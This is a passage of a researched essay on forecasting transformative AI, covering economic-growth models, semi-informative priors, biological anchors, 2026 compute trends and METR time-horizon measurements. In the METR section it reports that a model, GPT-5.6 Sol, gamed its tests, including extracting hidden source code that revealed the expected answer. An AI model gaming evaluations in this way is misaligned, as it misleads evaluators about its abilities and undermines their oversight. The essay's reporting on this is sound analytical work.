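where *Y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes. If *B* is positive, a larger economy grows faster, which makes sense if more people and more wealth produce more ideas and everyone can use an idea once it exists. Roodman's estimate of *B* is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46% and the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 6.8, the one after that 4.7, and infinitely many fit into about 32 years.

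With the random shocks included, the model produces very different histories from the same starting point. In one simulation output exploded to infinity by 3000 BC, and in others it still had not by AD 5000. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still arrives at 2047. He treats the infinite output as a sign that something the model leaves out will start to matter, not as a forecast. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, output collapsed instead of exploding.

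The model fits the broad sweep of history well, but it underestimated output during industrialization and has overestimated it since 1990. When Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Similar tests for 1870 and 1913 also put output above the 90th percentile, while the four data points since 1990 were all low relative to predictions. Output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, but an explosion in 2047 would require the next doubling to take only about nine. Hanson's preferred curve also implies faster recent growth than occurred, with output doubling every 12 or 13 years by 2020.

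One explanation for the slowdown is that the feedback loop between output and population has broken. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who had extra ideas, but in the last century or so richer societies have had fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that if ideas also get harder to find, we should expect steady growth until more output again produces more minds. AI could restore the loop if people can use their wealth to run more AIs that do research. But the date of the growth explosion would then depend on when such AI arrives, which we cannot learn from records of past output. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* sensibly recommends against using the model to date transformative AI, and values it mainly as an answer to people who say that such a change would contradict history.

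### One acceleration or separate jumps

Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early data can support any of these curves. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the claim, which the economist Michael Kremer made famous in 1993, that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. When Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700, *B* ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data did not rule out a constant growth rate.

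Garfinkel leans towards the view that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change in how growth works, and most prominent economic historians seem to agree with him. If population drove innovation, it is strange that the breakthrough came in Britain when China had about 30 times as many people. Population size also doesn't explain why South Korea has at times grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea.

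Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that discarding bad data removes one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration but adds none for separate jumps. A model with three modes should fit better because it has more adjustable parameters, but he thinks it fits the better-documented period since 1500 badly. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, even though any value above zero eventually leads to an explosion. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that these may all be over.

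Garfinkel's criticism of the data seems right, and it is a good reason to ignore the precision of a date like 2047. It is a much weaker reason to think another jump is unlikely. Garfinkel himself says that two past jumps should put the probability of at least one more above 50%, though he doesn't say by when. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* similarly argues that even someone who trusts none of the models should give some probability to growth speeding up again, because it has sped up a great deal in the past.

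The choice between the two accounts matters more for interpreting current growth. If growth accelerates smoothly, it should pick up well before an explosion, so decades of slow growth are evidence against one. There may be few early signs if growth instead comes in separate modes. Erdil estimates from past cases that a jump becomes visible less than half a doubling time before it happens, which today means less than a decade. Under the separate-modes account, ordinary growth now is therefore little evidence against a jump in the 2040s.

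### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy sets economic growth aside and treats AGI as a research goal that people have pursued since 1956. He imagines someone who knows only how much effort has gone into AI each year and that it has not yet produced AGI.

The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating an unknown but constant chance of success from a run of trials. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance. Applied to AGI with one trial a year, it implies a 91% chance of success within the first ten years of research, which is absurd. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose a lower first-trial probability *p*. After *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is

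$$\frac{1}{n+1/p}$$

Davidson considered ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields have tried to build, and inventions that transformed work and society, and settled on *p* = 1/300 as a central value. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364, or 0.27%. For the 16 years to 2036, multiply the chances of failing each year:

$$\frac{363}{364}\times\frac{364}{365}\times\cdots\times\frac{378}{379}=\frac{363}{379}\approx 0.958$$

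Almost all the terms cancel, leaving a 4.2% chance of success. The 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The choice of *p* has a much larger effect, since 1/1000 gives a 1.5% chance of success and 1/100 gives 8.9%.

Calendar years may be the wrong unit, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. As an alternative, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years as a trial. He estimated that the field was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so trials accumulated about 2.5 times as fast as in a typical field. The 64 past years count as 160 trials and the next 16 as 40, and the chance becomes roughly 40/(300 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

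A trial can also be a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. Computation was growing faster still, so more of these trials would take place by 2036. Davidson's estimates for AGI by 2036 were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with research starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| More researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
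| More computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Part of the rise in the last row comes from a different starting date. For the central figure, Davidson gives half the weight to the idea that serious attempts began only when researchers could afford as much computation as a human brain performs. He weighed all the versions together, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His plausible range for 2036 was 1% to 18%.

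Davidson deliberately left the capabilities of AI systems out of his method. He thought this made his near-term figures too high in 2021, when the best systems were still far from AGI. For the same reason, the figures would be too low once systems came close.

### How much proof a forecast needs

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky tries several simple ways of setting a prior on transformative AI this century and finds that few of them demand very strong evidence. Many people feel the idea is so wild that only overwhelming evidence could justify it. He suggests that this reaction usually rests on an unstated prior, some simple way of looking at the question that makes the event seem very unlikely.

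The most demanding prior treats this century as a random draw from all of humanity's centuries, past and future. If there are 1,000 to 100,000 of them, the chance that this one is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky put that chance at 15% to 30%. Even starting from 1 in 1,000, reaching 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180. He replies that this century should not be treated as a random draw, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He also argues that growth at the present rate cannot last more than about another 80 centuries.

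Starting from Davidson's estimates requires far weaker evidence. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060, while Davidson's method gives AGI a 13% chance by then. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7 would raise 13% to 50%. Karnofsky answers the objection that the economy has grown steadily for 200 years by saying that those years are a small and unusual part of the record. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he adds that this answer becomes somewhat weaker but still holds if Garfinkel is right about separate jumps. He concedes that the lack of any acceleration today makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

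Some scepticism is fair, because Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, which produced most of the reports he relies on, and because anyone can pick a comparison that suits them. But uncertainty about which comparison to use is a reason to avoid very low priors. Someone who gives equal weight to priors of 20% and 0.1% should average them and start at about 10%.

### A prior for the next ten years

Davidson's 8% converts to about 5% over ten years, and his range to roughly 1% to 12%. Erdil's formula gives just under 4% for half a doubling, before allowing for causes other than AI. Roodman's model gives a much higher figure, but it has overestimated growth for decades, so it deserves less weight. History therefore seems to support a prior of 1% to 12% that transformative AI arrives in the next ten years, with 4% or 5% as a reasonable middle.

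Past jumps are weaker evidence of how fast the change would unfold once it began. By Erdil's rough figures, the switch to farming took about 1,000 years, when output had been doubling every 100,000 years, and the switch to industry took about 200 years, when output had been doubling every 1,000. Applying the same ratios to a doubling time of 20 years gives a transition lasting between ten weeks and four years. This is at least a reason not to dismiss a fast takeoff as unprecedented.

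Present-day evidence can quickly outweigh priors like these. Two independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise a credence of 1% to 20%, 5% to 57%, and 12% to 77%. The choice of prior would still matter, but much less than the evidence. Another year without AGI only lowers Davidson's yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/365. Any large change in credence over the next few years should therefore come from what AI systems can do and how they are being built, and hardly at all from economic history.

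Davidson's 15% estimate already accounts for the fast growth in computation he expected, so treating that growth as new evidence would count it twice.

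## Computing power as a precursor

Davidson's method used growth in computation as one way to count attempts at AGI. A year earlier, his colleague Ajeya Cotra had based a whole forecast on that growth. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when an AI project would first be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. The report became one of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s, and enough time has passed to check its assumptions.

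Forecasting AGI from computing power is an old idea. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the number of operations per second that computers and brains perform, and predicted AGI in 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Cotra instead asked how much computation it takes to train an AI comparable to a brain.

### From the brain to a date

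Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 10²³ FLOP. Cotra estimated how many a transformative model would need with 2020 methods by using six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The medians below come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and the weights are Cotra's.

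| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
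| Long-horizon network | Feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. For the three network anchors she used the formula

$$\text{training FLOP}=F\times H\times KP^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the computation the model performs per second of experience, about 10¹⁶ FLOP, or ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values the network learns, and *KP*<sup>α</sup> is the number of examples it needs to learn them. *H* is the length of each example in seconds. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to master a new field might need months per example. Cotra considered values of *H* from a second to several years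 plausible and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

Because nobody had yet built a transformative model, she then ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷. A training run of 10²³ FLOP cost only about $1 million, so some company would probably have built such a model if that were enough. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

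The last step was to project how much computation developers could afford. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. While spending was doubling, the effective computation used in the largest run would grow about 2.5-fold a year. The resulting probability of transformative AI was 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, largely because she had come to think that automating most AI research would be enough to start a transformation.

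### Why measure computation at all

Cotra's projection combines more computation with better use of it. Davidson, in a later report for Open Philanthropy, called the product effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute}=\text{software efficiency}\times\text{physical computation}$$

If one FLOP with 2025 software trains a model as well as ten with 2020 software, a 2025 training run counts as ten times the FLOP it physically uses. This measure includes improvements to existing methods but not the discovery of an entirely different approach to AI.

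In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky thought that judging how close transformative AI is by what AI systems can do was unreliable, because experts could not agree on whether a new result was huge or minor. AI also acquires abilities in an unexpected order. Computers beat the best chess players long before they could reliably tell photographs of dogs from cats. If AI progressed from insect-level to mouse-level to human-level intellect, it might not match a ten-year-old until just before it matched a scientist.

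Karnofsky compared forecasting from computation to heating water. Water at 150°F isn't bubbling, but someone watching the thermometer can tell that it will boil at 212°F. Similarly, early in 2020 the growth in COVID-19 cases was a better guide to what was coming than the number of people in hospital.

Unlike the boiling point of water, the amount of computing power needed for transformative AI is unknown, which weakens the comparison. Cotra's anchors are guesses at that amount, and their medians differ by 13 orders of magnitude. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms of the method but valued it for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive.

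### What happened to the forecast

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation but badly wrong on algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI estimates that the actual gain was 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while she and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold.

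Alexander describes the distance to AGI in her model as about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold, so correcting the growth rate alone brings the date forward by a decade. Davidson's model had given a median of 2043, but it gave 2030 when the analyst John Crox put in Epoch AI's figures.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, where the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model. Later research found that the measured rate of progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and image recognition was by then an easy one. Cotra said she spent the least time on this part of her forecast. An early critique, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, also pointed out that little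 of her effort had gone into forecasting prices, spending and algorithms.

Her anchors can still serve as a rough scale. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would have taken 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute, about 10²⁹ FLOP. This exceeds the median of the lifetime anchor, and no transformation followed, so that anchor was probably too low. At 10.7-fold growth a year, developers would reach the short-horizon median in 2028, the medium-horizon one in 2030 and the long-horizon one in 2033. These dates are only as reliable as the estimate of algorithmic progress, and they assume that growth can continue.

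### Chips, money and power in 2026

Most of the following figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), as updated on 5 November.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | Recent trend |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
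| OpenAI's data centre power | About 3× | 2023 to 2025 |

The first three rows are consistent, because spending 3.5 times as much money at 1.49 times the computation per dollar buys about 5 times the computation. Growth was also fast before the current boom. Epoch AI finds that training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reports these figures and puts all investment in AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and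 infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have more than twice as much by January 2028. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes, and a company can build one in about two years.

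Spending and power are easier to follow than training runs. Companies have disclosed little about the computation behind their leading models since early 2025, so the fivefold trend is much less certain for the most recent ones. But companies also use their data centres to serve customers and run experiments, so a bigger data centre may not mean a bigger training run.

### How long the growth can last

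Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030, but some sources of growth, such as longer training runs, will run out earlier. Developers have lengthened training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than nine months are not worthwhile. Frontier models should reach that limit around 2027, with a plausible range of 2025 to 2029. Training computation would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

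A second source is the leading companies' growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the whole industry.

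The industry would struggle to quadruple total computing power every year. Even with better chips, investment would have to more than double annually, but that of the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year and already takes most of their operating profits. At the required rate, investment would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

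Without transformative AI, growth in computing power would therefore normally slow around the end of the decade. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also forecast that this growth would start slowing in about four years. The slowdown need not be abrupt, because even if investment stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips to those they already had, and newer chips would be better than older ones.

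### What continued growth and a break are worth

Suppose someone starts with a 5% credence in transformative AI within ten years, near the middle of the range that economic history supports. The precursor is that training computation stays on its expected path through 2028, allowing for the limit on training time, and they give this an 80% chance. If every future with transformative AI required it, the rule for expected precursors would give

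$$\frac{5\%}{0.80}=6.25\%$$

Two more years of building enormous data centres would thus raise the probability by little more than one percentage point. The increase should be smaller still, because better algorithms could bring about a transformation without so much hardware. If 90% of the futures with transformative AI stay on the path, the probability rises from 5% to 5% × 0.90/0.80, or 5.6%.

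Now suppose that growth falls well below the path. The strict rule would lower the credence to zero. With the more realistic assumption, 10% of the transformative futures include such a break, and the break had a 20% chance overall:

$$5\%\times\frac{0.10}{0.20}=2.5\%$$

A break would halve the credence, while continued growth would raise it by about an eighth.

How much a break should lower the probability depends heavily on its cause. If investors withdrew because larger models had stopped improving, the probability should fall further than this. If governments agreed to limit training, transformative AI might come later, but the agreement would not be evidence that it was harder to build. A break in reported training runs might mean only that companies had stopped reporting them.

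Faster growth than expected could be the most informative result. If total computing power were still quadrupling each year after the leading companies had absorbed most of the world's chips, investors would be committing sums that make sense only if AI is transforming the economy. This would be unlikely without transformative AI. But it would come late, and other signs would probably have appeared first.

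The importance of computing power suggests a slower takeoff. If chips are the main limit on AI progress, a system that improves its own software soon has to wait for factories to make more. This is one reason Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* puts the chance of a single system rapidly outgrowing the rest of the world below 20%. The argument is weaker if research effort, the other main input, can substitute for chips.

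### Whether capabilities follow

Computing power is an input, and a company can spend heavily on it with little result. Karnofsky noted that Cotra's method assumes computing power is the bottleneck. Developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to give a model an enormous number of attempts at a task, which may be very hard for a task like running a laboratory.

For this reason, people who accept similar trends can reach very different conclusions. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a tournament in which experienced forecasters predicted computing prices and spending. With their predictions as inputs, Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median forecaster gave 3.75%. Moving from the first figure to the second requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 14, so these forecasters evidently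 thought that computation would achieve far less than the model assumes.

The best reply comes from research on scaling, which tests how performance changes as developers use more computation. Epoch AI's framework cites a 2023 study by David Owen in which average scores on two broad collections of tests, BIG-bench and MMLU, rose smoothly and fairly predictably with scale. Some individual abilities seemed to appear suddenly, but mostly on narrow tasks that depend on whether a model has learned a particular method. Economically useful work usually combines many skills, so sudden jumps in some of them should average out.

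A shortage of training data could still prevent more computing power from producing more capable AI. The most efficient way to use more computation is to enlarge the model and its data at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computation needs only about ten times as much data. In 2022 researchers estimated that lower-quality internet text could meet the growing need for data until at least 2030. Scarce data on particular tasks, especially in robotics, looks like a more serious obstacle.

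Results since then mostly support the reply, but they also show that training computation is an incomplete guide. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that feature had improved by 6 points a year. The growth of training computation did not jump comparably when reasoning models arrived, so tracking only the size of training runs would have missed the change.

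High benchmark scores also don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on its index, real tasks from its office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

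## The length of tasks that AI can complete

Developers regularly replace AI benchmarks because each new generation of models masters the old ones, and a score on one test is a poor guide to a score on the next. In March 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation, proposed a common scale based on the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its chart of these time horizons quickly became one of the best-known pieces of evidence about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

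### How METR measures a time horizon

METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (Kwa, West and colleagues, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program 30 times faster at testing trading strategies takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. Software scores every attempt.

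To find these times, METR paid professionals, who averaged about five years' experience, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they could. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks without a successful attempt, METR's researchers estimated the time.

Each AI then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

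$$p=\sigma\big((\log h-\log t)\,\beta\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *β* is how steeply success falls with task length, and *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 0.86, the curve gives the AI a 77% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The chance is 80% at 24 minutes, so the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. For real models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

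METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AIs are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate used to define the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

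### From two seconds to twelve hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If that continued, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old one, and since 2024 it was 89 days instead of 109. Part of the apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks, which lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

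The first four rows of the table are METR's January estimates. The last row is from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
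| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The result for Opus 4.6 surprised even people who followed the trend closely. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast, made only weeks earlier, that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 had reached half that length by February. However, the interval around its estimate is wide. If o3's two-hour horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about five and a half hours by then, which is just inside the interval. Lee therefore thinks the acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

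There was also reason to expect any acceleration to be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Developers could increase spending on this method very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it became a large part, in 2026 or 2027, that spending could grow only as fast as computing power overall.

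### When the tasks ran out

METR can locate the 50% point on the curve only if the AI fails enough tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new version of the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

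The next problem was cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Excluding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. At the post-2023 rate of progress, the horizon would take about 20 months to grow from 11 to 270 hours.

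METR regards none of these figures as robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, and based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems a reasonable way to assess the model, but it means the test gave almost no new information about whether the trend was continuing.

Saturation reduces an indicator's likelihood ratio even when nobody disputes the result. Suppose someone with a 5% credence in rapid transformative AI thinks that a true horizon above 50 hours by the end of 2026 would occur in 70% of fast futures and 10% of ordinary ones. An accurate reading above 50 hours then has a likelihood ratio of 7 and raises the credence to 27%. But if the task suite has so few long tasks that strong models can score almost anything, that reading might occur in 50% of fast futures and 30% of ordinary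 ones. The ratio drops to 1.7, and the credence rises only to 8%. Saturation can also hide a plateau, because the results would look much the same whether horizons were stuck at 20 hours or heading for 200.

METR has tried to get around the ceiling in two ways. In July 2026 it introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is the better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The measure does not run out of hard tasks in the same way, because it is based on the amount of improvement instead of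 a pass or a fail.

The other approach is a harder task suite, which METR released in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

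### Tidy tasks, few people and a 50% bar

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the original chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He points out that tasks that software can score leave little room for open-ended work or value judgements. None of METR's tasks required the AI to cooperate or compete with anyone, and mistakes had serious consequences in very few of them. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, the goals may change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

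METR's researchers had raised much of this themselves and tested it. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. This is some evidence that the trend applies beyond tidy problems, though all the tasks were tidy enough to score automatically. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are far shorter than the chart suggests.

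Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research distinguishes software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check from all other tasks, and this distinction explains much of the disagreement. On the easily checked tasks, an AI can write some code, run the tests, fix whatever failed and try again, so even a very long task becomes a series of small corrections. Developers can also train AI on these tasks with reinforcement learning, because success can be rewarded automatically. Choosing a research direction allows neither, because months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was right. An AI could therefore have a time horizon of months on easily checked software tasks and only hours on other work. METR's original suite consists almost entirely of tasks that are easy to check.

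Witkin's second complaint is that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. The times do depend on who does the work. On some of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AIs' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that holds more widely, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to one to three hours of work by someone who knows the project well.

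Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. If every human time were double its true value, every model's horizon would also double, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about five months of progress at the post-2023 rate. The analysis could not rule out a more serious bias, that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The human times for long tasks would then be too short, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

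The psychologist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that the main problem with generative AI has always been reliability, which a graph based on only 50% success does not address. If the curve has the same slope as the example above, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of about half an hour, which supports his objection.

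Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons double every 204 days, almost the same rate as 50% horizons. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, it reaches any given length about 16 months later with horizons doubling every seven months, and ten months later at the faster pace. Requiring higher reliability therefore delays the date but doesn't change the direction of the trend. The trend at 99% is unknown, because METR would need many more tasks to measure it, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

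An earlier objection from Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, that human time is a flawed measure of difficulty, may be the hardest to answer. Marcus raises it in *The latest AI scaling graph*, though he praises the care that went into the tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes that some spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI, and that other tasks would take people an extremely long time but AI very little.

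In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026) tested how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. They found a strong relationship across METR's task suite, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those in the suite, which are the tasks forecasters want to extrapolate to.

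### What the trend is worth, and where it leads

In 2025 the chart was a useful indicator, partly because it could have counted against either optimists or sceptics. If horizons had stopped growing at an hour or two, forecasts of early transformative AI would have become much less plausible. But even the trend of horizons doubling every seven months implied that AI would not complete month-long tasks before 2028. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* therefore read the study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, not as a sign that AGI was five years away.

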